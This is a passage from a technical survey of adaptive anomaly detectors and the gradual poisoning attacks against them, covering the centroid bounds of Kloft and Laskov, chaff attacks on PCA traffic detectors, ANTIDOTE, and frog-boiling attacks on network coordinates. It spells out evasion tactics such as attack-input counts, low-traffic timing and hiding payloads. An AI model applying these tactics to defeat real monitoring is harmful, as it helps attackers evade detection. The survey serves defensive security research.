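2. If it finds one, it moves that distribution's mean and variance towards the new colour. If it finds none, it replaces the least probable distribution with a new one centred on the new colour, with a high variance and a low weight.
3. It multiplies all weights by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate, and adds α to the weight of the matching distribution.
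4. It ranks the distributions by weight divided by standard deviation and takes them from the top until their weights add up to more than a share T. These form the background, and a colour that matches none of them is foreground.

Both kinds of absorption occur in this model. The moving means follow slow changes in the light, while the weights allow a new colour to join the background. Suppose a car parks on a stretch of bare road. The road's distribution starts with a weight close to 1, and after k frames without a match its weight is (1 − α)^k. While the road still ranks first, the car joins the background once the road's weight is no longer above T, which takes about

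k = ln(1/T)/α

frames. Stauffer and Grimson gave no values for α or T. Power and Schoonees (2002), in *Understanding Background Mixture Models for Foreground Segmentation*, complained that the main papers on the method lack the detail needed to replicate it easily. At α = 0.002 and T = 0.6, the car becomes background after about 255 frames. Stauffer and Grimson's computer processed 11 to 13 frames a second, so this would have taken a little over 20 seconds.

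A higher T lets the background include more colours, which helps with swaying leaves or a flag in the wind, but the parked car also joins the background sooner. At T = 0.9, this takes about 53 frames, or between four and five seconds at the same frame rate.

The system keeps the road's distribution after the car becomes part of the background. If the car leaves just after that point, the road's distribution still has a weight of about 0.6, and the system immediately classifies the bare road as background. If the car stays for 1,000 frames, the road's weight falls to about 0.14 and the car's rises to about 0.86. Assuming the two distributions have equal variances, the system then classifies the bare road as foreground for about 183 frames after the car leaves.

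Stauffer and Grimson considered this kind of promotion the right behaviour because they wanted to track moving people and vehicles. They pointed out that if a static object had to stay longer than whatever was there before, its pixels might count as foreground for an arbitrarily long time, and the accumulating errors would make tracking worse. Their system ran almost continuously for 16 months, through rain and snow. In one ten-minute test it tracked every object that entered the scene, 33 cars and 34 people, with a few counting errors. This is good evidence that the method works for moving objects. But a system that looks for abandoned luggage needs to keep flagging a bag left on a platform, and this model would absorb the bag into the background as quickly as a parked car.

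An object that comes and goes may never be absorbed into the background. If the car appears in 30 per cent of frames, at short and regular intervals, the road's weight stays near 0.7, above T = 0.6, and the system continues to flag the car. With these settings, a new colour has to appear in more than about 40 per cent of recent frames before the system accepts it as background.

### Groups of unknown inputs

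Detectors for general data streams often add flagged inputs to their model in whole groups. An early example is OLINDDA, the OnLIne Novelty and Drift Detection Algorithm, which Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama (2009) presented as a way to discover new concepts without labels. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), OLINDDA marks an input that fits no known group as unknown and puts it in a short-term queue. It periodically divides the queue into groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. It then merges each group with a similar existing one, or adds it as a new group if none is similar.

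A group must first pass a test of cohesiveness and representativeness, meaning that its members lie close together and there are enough of them. Spinosa and colleagues report that the groups OLINDDA found were pure and matched real classes, and that it ignored outliers and unrepresentative groups. That is a success for a system meant to discover new classes, but a recurring fault can also produce a tight, well-populated group, so passing the test is weak evidence that the inputs should count as normal.

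MINAS, a similar algorithm from 2013, labels a new group "drift" if it lies close to the known groups and "novelty" if it lies far away. It adds drift to its model of normal but keeps a novelty as a separate pattern that an operator can inspect. A slowly developing fault is more likely to count as drift, because its first unusual readings lie just outside the normal region.

Repeated extensions can move the boundary a long way. Suppose a detector treats a group as drift if its centre is within 5 of the centre of any group it already counts as normal, and normal data start at 0. A group that first appeared at 20 would be a novelty. But if a fault moves to 4, 8, 12, 16 and then 20, staying at each value long enough to form an accepted group, each group is only 4 from the previous one, and after five extensions the detector accepts 20 as normal. The gate on ordinary updates doesn't prevent this,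 because the extensions use the inputs that the gate has rejected.

A detector that queues unknown inputs can also absorb rare but recurring faults more easily. The background model measures a new colour's share of all recent frames, while a queue contains only flagged inputs. Suppose a fault makes up 1 per cent of a stream, the queue holds 100 inputs, and few other inputs are unknown. After about 10,000 inputs, the queue will contain almost only examples of the fault. Unless the detector discards old entries, it could then learn the fault as normal even though it was always rare.

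Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, avoids automatic promotion by using two copies of an autoencoder. One copy detects drift and retrains on the latest batch whenever its reconstruction errors have risen significantly. The other recognises unknown inputs and updates only on request, after somebody has confirmed that a new class has appeared. A recurring fault therefore can't become normal just by triggering the drift test. However, the second copy may also classify normal inputs that have drifted as unknown until somebody updates it. Komorniczak didn't measure this effect, since the streams she used to test how well the method recognises unknown inputs contained new classes but no drift in the known ones.

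### AnDri and short-lived normal patterns

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) presents AnDri, a time-series detector designed to accept new normal behaviour quickly without accepting recurring anomalies. AnDri cuts a series into short overlapping stretches and stores the typical shapes as normal patterns. Each pattern has a distance threshold, which determines whether a new stretch matches it, and a frequency threshold, which determines whether the pattern is currently active.

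AnDri scores each new stretch by its distance to the nearest active pattern. A pattern is active if its average membership over a recent window reaches the frequency threshold. A stretch within the distance threshold of a pattern has a membership of 1, and membership falls exponentially beyond that distance. The pattern for a winter's day may therefore be inactive in July, so a winter-like reading then would get a high score. AnDri keeps inactive patterns and can reactivate this one when winter returns.

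If no pattern is active, AnDri looks for a new one in the recent window. It groups stretches that are similar and close together in time, discards groups below a minimum size, and adds any remaining group as a new pattern if it differs enough from its existing patterns. Park and colleagues allow other triggers, such as a run of high anomaly scores or a sharp rise in the number of anomalies. In one of their examples, two recent anomalies trigger an update, and AnDri adds a new pattern based on the two stretches that follow.

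Suppose the window holds 20 stretches, the frequency threshold is 0.6, and a machine with one normal pattern develops a fault that doesn't match it at all. After eight faulty stretches in a row, the old pattern's average membership is 12/20 = 0.6, so it stays active. After the ninth, the average falls to 0.55 and AnDri has no active pattern. It then searches the window and, if the minimum group size is nine or less, can promote the nine faulty stretches to normal. If the fault is intermittent and never affects more than eight of any 20 stretches, the old pattern stays active and AnDri keeps flagging the fault. The protection against recurring anomalies therefore works only if they are intermittent and the designer doesn't add a trigger that responds to repeated anomalies.

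Park and colleagues tested AnDri on six datasets against six other online methods. The first two, hourly rainfall in Canada and traffic on Californian highways, contain natural seasonal or weekly changes. The third combines server and traffic data, and the fourth consists of air temperatures with artificial anomalies. The last two have many variables. The table shows the AUROC and the highest F1 score at any threshold. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with recall.

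| Dataset | AnDri, AUROC | Best other, AUROC | AnDri, F1 | Best other, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Highway traffic | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Servers and traffic | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Air temperature | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Server machines | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Simulated system | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

AnDri had the highest AUROC on all four single-variable datasets, but its F1 scores were lower than the best rival's on the two datasets with many variables. An F1 of 0.29 on rainfall is low. If precision and recall were equal, 71 per cent of the alerts would be false and the detector would miss 71 per cent of the anomalies, even though the threshold was chosen with access to the labels.

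Much of AnDri's advantage seems to come from grouping stretches that are close together in time. When Park and colleagues replaced this grouping with ordinary hierarchical clustering in the offline version, its AUROC on highway traffic fell from 0.86 to 0.53. Grouping by time lets AnDri accept patterns that are common for a week or a month but rare over the whole series, such as heavy summer rain or holiday traffic. Promoting these legitimate patterns is desirable because the operator doesn't want an alarm every summer. The rainfall labels reflect the same view of normality, since they come from comparing each day's rain with regional and seasonal averages from the past 10 to 30 years. AnDri doesn't have those records, so it has to treat local frequency as evidence that a pattern is normal, and it could therefore also accept the readings from a pump that runs badly for a month.

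The minimum group size controls how much repetition AnDri needs before it treats a pattern as normal. Park and colleagues varied this minimum at two rainfall stations. At the station with heavier and more frequent rain, AUROC fell when the minimum was below 2 per cent of the data, because AnDri then treated short spells of abnormal rain as normal. Their default of 1 per cent is below that level. A higher minimum would avoid this error but would also make AnDri treat more short-lived normal patterns as anomalies. On the traffic data, the minimum made little difference.

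Delayed reporting can remove the initial alarms as well. When a new pattern appears, AnDri flags its first stretches because the pattern isn't active yet. Park and colleagues suggest waiting for a few more inputs before reporting a score, so that AnDri can score the early stretches against the new pattern. In their example, a delay of one stretch removes two false alarms. If the new pattern is a fault and AnDri activates it within the delay, the operator never receives an alarm.

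## How much data does an attacker need to move the model of normal?

An attacker can choose inputs that drift as fast as the detector can follow, in whatever direction they want. Researchers have worked out how many inputs an attacker needs to move the centroid detector's model of normal. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published the first result in 2006, for a detector that keeps all its data. Kloft and Laskov extended it to detectors that discard old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic.

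### What the attacker can do

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular input, the target, which lies outside the ball. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the method, the training data and the current centre, and can send new inputs but cannot alter or delete old ones. They assume the method is known because a security tool should remain safe even when outsiders know how it works. They justify the assumption about the training data by pointing out that an eavesdropper on the same network sees roughly what the detector sees. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* also assumes that the attacker knows the training data, though for a different kind of learner. It says this is generally unrealistic, but that an attacker could use a substitute sample from the same distribution. Overestimating the attacker's knowledge does no harm here, because a limit that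 holds for a fully informed attacker also holds for a less informed one.

The detector starts from clean data, keeps its radius fixed and updates only on inputs it accepts. Every poisoning input therefore has to lie within one radius of the current centre. This means the attack takes many inputs, but the detector flags none of them.

Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement D, which is how far the centre has moved towards the target, in radii. If c_0 is the original centre, c_i the centre after i attack inputs, and u the direction from c_0 to the target (a vector of length 1), then

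D_i = (c_i − c_0) · u / r

The detector accepts the target once the centre is within one radius of it, so if the target is six radii from the original centre, the attacker must move the centre five radii (D = 5). For the pump with centre (10, 4) and radius 3, a reading of (28, 4) is six radii away.

### Two bounds

Every input that the detector accepts has the form c + b, where c is the current centre and b is a step no longer than r. If the detector uses the growing mean and starts with n clean inputs, the i-th attack input has a weight of 1/(n + i) and moves the centre by b/(n + i). The centre moves furthest towards the target when b points straight at the target and has length r, so the best attack input always lies on the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to the target. For the pump, the first such input is (13, 4).

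Each such input adds 1/(n + i) to D, which gives

D_i = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Solving for i gives the number of inputs the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Now suppose the detector uses the exponentially weighted mean with h = 1/n. The best attack input is the same, but its weight is always 1/n, so each one adds 1/n to D and

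D_i = i/n

A window of n inputs that discards a random one gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov say that a window that discards its oldest input can be handled similarly, and its centre also moves in proportion to the number of attack inputs. But the attacker does better against this window, because the oldest inputs lie behind the moving centre and discarding them pushes it further forward. Once the attack is under way, the centre moves about two radii for every n inputs, which agrees with the speed limit of 2r/(n + 1) in the previous section.

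The table shows how many attack inputs are needed with n = 1,000.

| Displacement D | All data kept | Constant rate, h = 1/n | Window, oldest out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 2,670 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 | 5,170 |

At D = 5, the attacker needs about 147,000 inputs if the detector keeps all its data, but only 5,000 if it forgets at a constant rate. For a target just outside the ball, the difference almost disappears. The real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the ball, so a detector that never forgets is hardly safer against them.

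Retraining less often also increases the number of inputs an attacker needs. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) analysed a detector that retrains in rounds on everything it has accepted. The centre doesn't move between rounds, so the attacker places a whole batch of inputs at the same point on the edge. The centre then moves at most one radius per round, however large the batch. Large early batches also slow its later movement, because those points stay in the average. In their simplest model, which has no honest data, a displacement of 5 takes at least 55 inputs with unlimited rounds, 198 with ten rounds and 3,125 with six. If the model starts with n honest inputs, the bound n(e^D − 1) applies again.

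### Why forgetting helps the attacker

If a detector keeps all its data, the n clean inputs it started with continue to slow the movement of its centre. The attacker's earlier inputs also slow it, because they lie behind the current centre. With n = 1,000, after 9,000 attack inputs, each new one moves the centre by only a ten-thousandth of a radius.

At a constant rate, the ten-thousandth attack input moves the centre as far as the first, because the old data that resisted the attack lose their influence. The detector follows legitimate drift for the same reason. The previous section showed that it can absorb a steady drift of at most hr per step, and this attack moves the centre at that speed. Any h that lets the centre follow legitimate drift at a given speed therefore also lets an attacker move it at that speed.

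Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. With n = 10,000, the attacker needs 50,000 inputs instead of 5,000 for D = 5, but the detector also follows legitimate drift only a tenth as fast.

### Discarding the nearest neighbour

Discarding the stored point nearest to the new input seems safer, because swapping two close points barely moves the centre and keeps the points in the window varied.

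The attacker can get round this by choosing which point to replace. Each stored point has a cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored point, and a new input replaces the point whose cell it lands in. The attacker finds the place in each cell that is furthest ahead of the stored point in the direction of the target, then uses the cell with the largest gain. If a cell is about to leave the ball as the ball moves, the attacker has to replace its point first, because afterwards no accepted input could replace it and it would hold the centre back permanently.

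Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on windows of 100 points in 2 to 100 dimensions, with 500 attack inputs per run. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case. In two dimensions it moved slowly, about as far in total as it would have with a growing mean. In 100 dimensions it moved faster than a constant rate of 1/100.

The protection fades because nearest neighbours are far apart when there are many dimensions. For a rough estimate, Kloft and Laskov treat the cells as n equal balls that fill the large one, so each has a radius of about r × n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. With 100 points, that radius is 0.1r in two dimensions, 0.75r in 16 and 0.95r in 100. The estimate never exceeds r, so it can't explain why the attack overtook the constant-rate rule. The web requests in their experiments behave like high-dimensional data, since it took about 250 principal components to capture 99 per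 cent of the variance in 1,000 requests.

### Honest traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied every input. Kloft and Laskov next suppose that each input comes from the attacker with probability s and otherwise from honest users, whose mean input is the original centre. They also assume for now that the detector accepts all honest inputs.

An attack input still moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest input pulls it back, by D/n on average, because honest inputs are centred a distance D behind it. The expected displacement therefore changes at each step by

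(s − (1 − s)D)/n

The pull gets stronger as the centre moves away, and the centre stops advancing when the two effects balance:

D = s/(1 − s)

Starting from zero, the expected displacement of the centre after i inputs of both kinds is (1 − (1 − (1 − s)/n)^i) × s/(1 − s). However long the attack lasts, the expected displacement never exceeds s/(1 − s). This limit is 0.053 radii if the attacker has 5 per cent of the traffic, 0.25 radii at 20 per cent, and one radius at 50 per cent.

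The ratio s/(1 − s) is also the number of attack inputs per honest input, so the attacker has to send more than D inputs for every honest one to move the centre by D. To reach the target at D = 5, the attacker must send more than five for every honest one, or over 83 per cent of the traffic.

The limit does not depend on the window size n, which only affects how soon the centre gets close to it. With s = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the expected displacement is 0.032 after 1,000 inputs. It reaches 0.052 after 5,000 inputs, about 250 of them from the attacker, and barely increases after that.

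Kloft and Laskov conclude that an attack on a target beyond the limit fails even with infinite effort. However, their theorem limits only the average displacement, and the attacker needs the target to be inside the ball just once. The centre fluctuates around its average because normal and attack inputs arrive in random order. With s = 0.05 and n = 1,000, their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of about 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit. With n = 100,000, it allows only 0.0024. In their simulation with the larger window, the measured displacement followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 inputs. Against a detector with a small window, a patient attacker may be able to push the centre past the limit.

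### Switching off updates when false positives rise

As the ball moves, honest inputs on the side it is moving away from fall outside it. A gated detector rejects these, so it stops learning from inputs that would have pulled the ball back.

Suppose a pump runs at two speeds, half the time at each, and the readings lie 0.9 radii on either side of the centre. An attacker supplies 10 per cent of the inputs and pushes the centre towards the high-speed readings. The formula predicts that the centre will stop at 0.11 radii. But once it passes 0.1, the low-speed readings are more than one radius away, and the detector rejects them all. The remaining high-speed readings then pull the centre forward, and it stops at about 1.12 radii, ten times as far as predicted.

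The detector would by then be flagging half of the pump's honest readings, which an operator could hardly miss. Kloft and Laskov turn this into a safeguard. They set a cap a on the false positive rate, and if the rate exceeds it, the system loads a safe earlier state and temporarily switches off updates. With the cap in place, the expected displacement is at most

(s + a(1 − s)) / ((1 − s)(1 − a))

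The formula comes from the same balance as before. The attacker pushes the centre with strength s. The detector still accepts at least a share 1 − a of the honest inputs, which pull back with a strength of at least (1 − s)(1 − a)D. The rejected honest inputs lie mostly behind the centre, so the accepted ones are no longer centred on the starting point. This offset can add at most a(1 − s) to the push, because no honest input lies more than one radius from the original centre.

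With s = 0.05 and a = 0.005, the limit is 0.05475/0.94525 ≈ 0.058, slightly above the 0.053 for a detector that accepts every honest input. With a = 0.1 it would be 0.17, so the cap has to be low. The proof also assumes that honest data are symmetric along the attack direction, so that a reset doesn't move the centre towards the target. Kloft and Laskov admit that this assumption can fail when the detector uses a kernel.

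The system needs a reliable estimate of the false positive rate before it updates the model with new data. Kloft and Laskov propose storing incoming data for, say, 24 hours, estimating the rate, and only then updating.

### Experiments on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. The attacks were 69 examples from 20 classes of exploit, all from Metasploit, a toolkit security testers use to break into systems. They described each request by how often each three-byte sequence occurs in it, and scaled the counts so that long and short requests were comparable.

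The detector worked well before any poisoning. It averaged 0.987 out of 1, on a version of the AUROC that counts only false positive rates below 1 per cent, when tested on exploits that Kloft and Laskov had not used to tune it.

Kloft and Laskov first gave the attacker full control of the updates and used a 250-request window that discards the nearest neighbour. All 20 attacks succeeded after roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2 to 35 per cent of the window size. The centre moved about half as fast as i/n because the attacker had to send real requests. The ideal attack point is a list of byte-sequence frequencies, and often no request has exactly those frequencies. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of normal requests, which made the attack requests longer and more conspicuous. They suggest hiding the joined pieces in the body of a request type that needs no body, since the server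 ignores that body.

They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need to get each exploit accepted. They trained the detector on 1,000 requests, set the radius to give a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and measured how far each exploit lay outside the ball. Since D can't exceed s/(1 − s), the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D). The table shows four of the 20 exploits, including the nearest and the furthest. The last column applies the same ratio to the server's roughly 14,500 requests a day.

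| Exploit | Distance outside the ball, in radii | Critical share of traffic | Attack requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | 840 |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 1,410 |
| IIS Unicode attack | 0.153 | 13.3% | 2,220 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 2,600 |

Fifteen of the 20 exploits needed between 13 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, summarise the range as 5 to 15 per cent and consider it a potentially major obstacle for attackers on busy sites. On the site they recorded, it is a small obstacle, because even the hardest exploit takes about one request every 33 seconds. On a site with a million honest requests a day, the attacker would need to send about two a second. A single computer can do that, although somebody might notice so many requests from one source.

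An attacker can also attack when traffic is low. Suppose the server receives 100 honest requests an hour at night, the detector uses h = 1/1,000, and the attacker sends another 100 requests an hour. With the attacker sending half the traffic, the expected displacement reaches 0.179 after about 394 requests, so the WebDAV exploit gets through in roughly two hours. The attacker's share of the whole day's traffic would be far below 15 per cent. The displacement depends on the attacker's share of the requests within the detector's memory, and a shorter memory makes it easier for the attacker to outnumber the honest requests.

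To check the critical shares, Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on a detector with a constant adaptation rate. The WebDAV attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per cent; the predicted threshold was 15.2. The WebAdmin attack failed with 4.5 per cent and succeeded with 6 per cent; the predicted threshold was 5.5. These results support the formula well, but they only narrow the thresholds to ranges of 2 and 1.5 percentage points. The predictions also leave out the cap on false positives. With the cap set at a = 0.005, the theorem guarantees that the attacks fall short on average only when the attacker's share of the traffic is below about 14.8 per cent for WebDAV and 5.0 per cent for WebAdmin.

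### What happens when honest data drift

The traffic-share theorem assumes that honest inputs always come from the same distribution, centred on the detector's starting point. The experiments met this assumption because Kloft and Laskov drew the honest requests repeatedly from a fixed set of 500. But if honest data never changed, the operator could freeze the detector and avoid poisoning altogether, so the theorem's guarantee is strongest in the cases where the detector has the least need to update.

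When honest data do drift, they pull the centre towards their current average. If the drift is slow enough for the detector to keep up, s/(1 − s) limits how far the attacker can move the centre away from that average, but the total movement from the starting point has no limit. Suppose ordinary web traffic has drifted 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit. The attacker only has to cover the remaining 0.079 radii, which takes 7.3 per cent of the traffic instead of 15.2, so an attacker who can wait for a favourable drift may need only half the usual share. If the traffic has drifted 0.1 radii the other way, the attacker needs 21.8 per cent.

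The theorem also assumes that the first training set contains no exploits and that the radius is fixed. If exploits were already present, the centre may begin closer to the target. Kloft and Laskov defend the fixed radius by noting that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that attackers could also poison a radius learned from the data.

The cap on false positives depends on a sample of inputs known to be honest. Kloft and Laskov set aside 500 honest requests in their experiments. That is a small sample for measuring a rate of 0.5 per cent, since three rejected requests exceed the cap. A detector with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would reject three or more in about 1.4 per cent of such samples and switch off its updates unnecessarily. A larger sample solves that problem, but any fixed sample becomes outdated.

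If honest inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the earlier one-dimensional detector with a radius of 3 initially rejects 0.27 per cent of the trusted sample. If the honest inputs drift by 0.4 and the centre follows them, the detector rejects 0.5 per cent of that sample and the cap stops the updates. The centre has then moved by only 0.13 radii, with no attacker involved. Reloading the original centre would make the detector reject more honest inputs, because they are no longer centred there.

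The operator could replace the old sample with recent traffic. If the new sample includes only accepted inputs, it will contain few or no false positives however far the centre has moved. If it includes everything, the operator has to assume that the rejected inputs are legitimate, which may be impossible to check without labels. An attacker can exploit this assumption by sending obvious junk. With a cap of 0.5 per cent, junk that makes up little more than 0.5 per cent of the traffic is enough to switch off the updates. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that use junk to cause false alarms but don't analyse them. Such an attack freezes the model without getting the target accepted, and legitimate drift then causes the false alarms that updating was supposed to prevent.

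## Has gradual poisoning worked against statistical detectors?

In experiments, gradual poisoning has worked against several statistical detectors besides the centroid. It has kept a detector on a network backbone from flagging a flood of traffic, made computers miscalculate the distances between them, and caused face matchers to accept a stranger.

### A detector for backbone traffic

An internet backbone connects a small number of sites, called points of presence, where customers' traffic enters and leaves. The traffic from one site to another is called a flow, and each link carries many flows. A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with traffic, which makes one flow unusually large. In 2004, Lakhina and colleagues proposed using PCA to detect such floods from the total load on each link.

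Every five minutes, the detector receives a list of link loads. It keeps the four directions along which past loads varied most and flags any list whose component outside those directions is too large.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) asked whether an attacker could make this detector miss a later flood. They used traffic from Abilene, an American research backbone whose 12 points of presence give 144 flows. In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), they studied the attack in more detail and proposed a defence. They assumed that the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged.

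The attacker controls customers or a router at one point of presence. In the week before the flood, they add extra traffic, called chaff, to the flow that will carry the flood. They can't delete or delay other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

### Why chaff turns the learned directions

PCA chooses its directions by variance alone. A constant extra load would only shift the mean, which PCA subtracts, so the attacker has to vary the amount of chaff. If this adds enough variance on the links that the target flow uses, one of the learned directions shifts towards those links. The detector then treats part of any flood on that flow as normal variation.

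Suppose ordinary loads vary independently along two directions, with variance 9 along the first and variance 1 along the second, and a flood would push them along the second. A detector that keeps only the direction with the most variance picks the first, so a flood of size 10 leaves a remainder of 10. If an attacker adds random noise along the second direction, the learned direction stays the same until the noise's variance exceeds 8. It then switches to the second direction, and the flood leaves no remainder.

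Chaff that varies with the ordinary traffic takes effect sooner. If the attacker adds chaff in the second direction equal to half of each ordinary deviation, the chaff's variance is only 2.25, but the learned direction turns by about 29 degrees and the flood's remainder falls to about 8.8.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared two attackers who poison a detector by adding extra traffic, called chaff. One adds chaff at random times. The other watches the link where their own traffic enters the backbone and adds chaff only when the load is above average, adding more as the load rises. For the same amount of chaff, the attacker who watched the link did more damage.

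### Results on Abilene

After training on clean traffic, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Chaff that raised the average load on the target flow's links by 4 per cent doubled the miss rate, and chaff that raised the load by 10 per cent increased the miss rate to 24 per cent. Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector.

The chaff is more conspicuous than the 10 per cent figure suggests. Twelve flows enter the backbone at each point of presence. If they were the same size, chaff equal to 10 per cent of the entry link's load would more than double the target flow. An operator who measured flows individually might notice this, but the detector uses only link totals.

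In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees every link, knows future traffic and can add chaff anywhere. They considered this attacker unrealistic but wanted to find the method's limits. Even this attacker did best by adding chaff only to the links of the target flow. The detector missed 38 per cent of floods when the attacker added 10 per cent extra traffic, and more than 90 per cent when the attacker added 30 per cent, although that much chaff would probably attract attention.

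The clean rate of 4 per cent comes from favourable conditions, because Rubinstein and colleagues chose the two consecutive weeks in which PCA missed the fewest floods and used floods of one fixed size on every flow. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues used a week of data from Abilene and from a second backbone, and found PCA hard to tune even without an attacker. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, that paper also showed that ordinary routing outages can distort the directions PCA learns. The poisoning experiments therefore show how much poisoning harms a PCA detector that is working well, and an operator's detector may be less accurate even before it is poisoned.

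### Poisoning over several weeks

In the boiling-frog version, the attacker begins with a little chaff and adds more each week. The operator retrains the detector from scratch every week, but uses the previous week's detector to filter the new training data. Any chaff it doesn't flag stays in that data, so the new detector tolerates slightly more.

With growth of 5 per cent a week, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after three weeks. If the increases compound, the links carry about 16 per cent more traffic by the third week. This is more than the attacker added in the one-week attack that gave a 24 per cent chance of evasion, but no single week brings a large change. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the same trade-off, in which the attacker needs much less chaff but must attack for somewhat longer.

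For the boiling-frog tests in 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues simulated traffic with the same daily and weekly cycles every week, plus random noise and occasional anomalies. They had six months of real measurements, but these changed so much from week to week that PCA didn't work consistently even without poisoning. They regarded the simulation as an easy case for the detector, which makes the attack's success more impressive. But because the simulated cycles never changed, the tests didn't require anyone to distinguish chaff from natural drift. Natural drift could hide the chaff, or it could counteract the attack by shifting the directions PCA learns.

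### A subspace that outliers can't easily turn

ANTIDOTE replaces variance with a measure that a few extreme values barely affect, the median absolute deviation (MAD). For numbers r_1, …, r_n it is

MAD = 1.486 × median of |r_i − median(r)|

The constant in the median absolute deviation (MAD) makes it agree with the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The values 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a MAD of about 1.5. If an attacker changes the 8 to 80, the standard deviation rises to about 33, while the MAD doesn't change.

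The method searches for the direction along which the link loads have the largest MAD, removes the variation along it, and repeats the search until it has the required number of directions. It measures loads relative to a multidimensional version of the median instead of the mean. The threshold also needs protection, because the detector estimates it from the same poisoned week. Rubinstein and colleagues fit a Laplace distribution to the squared remainders, using the median and the MAD to set its centre and width. A Laplace distribution allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution does.

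In one of their illustrations, the all-knowing attacker poisons 35 per cent of the data, which swings the main PCA direction towards the target flow but moves the robust one noticeably less. In the wider tests, moderate amounts of chaff brought ordinary PCA close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE missed fewer floods under poisoning, rejected more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly all the flows. On clean data, its false positive and false negative rates differed little from those of PCA. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later chapter on the same work, also reports a significantly lower false positive rate for ANTIDOTE under poisoning.

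Unusual measurements have little effect on a robust estimate as long as they are a minority. If chaff or legitimate drift affects most of the week's measurements, those measurements determine the median. ANTIDOTE therefore makes poisoning harder, but it can't distinguish gradual poisoning from a lasting change in how people use the network.

### Lying in small steps about network distance

File-sharing programs run faster if each computer downloads from peers that answer quickly. Measuring the delay to every peer would take too many messages, so a network coordinate system gives each computer a position in an imaginary space. The distance between two computers in that space predicts the delay between them. In Vivaldi, a well-known example, each computer regularly asks some of its peers for their positions and times their replies. It moves a little closer to a peer if the predicted delay was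 too long, and further away if it was too short.

A peer can easily lie about its position. In 2007, Zage and Nita-Rotaru added two filters to reject suspicious replies. The first checks how far the peer has moved since its last reply, the error it reports for its own position, and the delay. It accepts a reply only if these three values fall inside an ellipsoid fitted to the latest replies (64 in the tests below). The second applies a similar test to five values collected over the computer's whole time in the network. Replies that fail either filter don't move the computer and don't enter the filters' history, so this is a gated update.

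In 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues defeated both filters in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*. The attacker first reports a position close to the victim's, then shifts it by the same small step in the same direction at each later request, and the victim follows. Because the filters compare the latest movement with earlier movements, each small step looks ordinary however far the reported position has moved in total.

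Chan-Tin and colleagues say the attack works by gradually widening the range that the victim accepts. That widening may contribute, but with a constant step the reported movements don't grow, so filters that never updated might have accepted the same false reports. The experiment is stronger evidence against tests that compare each input only with the previous one than against updating itself.

### The damage on PlanetLab

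Chan-Tin and colleagues ran the system on about 400 machines in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. They measured the relative error of the predicted delays, so an error of 0.5 means a prediction is off by half the true delay. Without attackers, the median error was about 0.11. When attackers made up 5 per cent of the machines, the median error rose to 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14 hours.

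The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. With 11 per cent attackers and steps of 2 milliseconds, the error didn't begin to rise until four hours into the attack, and it was 0.25 after more than six hours. Perhaps the faster result came from larger steps. The evidence of long-term damage is clearer, since the error also exceeded 0.5 after nearly 15 hours in the experiment that varied the share of attackers.

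For comparison, they had 11 per cent of the machines report random positions in a network with no filters, and the error stayed between 0.20 and 0.23. The error was therefore slightly higher in a network with filters when the false reports were small and consistent than in an unfiltered network when they were random.

Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, an extended version from 2011, varied the size of the step:

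| Step (ms) | Effect with 11 per cent attackers |
|---|---|
| 2 | error starts to rise after 4 hours |
| 5 or 10 | error starts to rise after 2 hours; about 0.6 at hour 16 with a step of 10 |
| 50 or 100 | about 0.4 at hour 16 |
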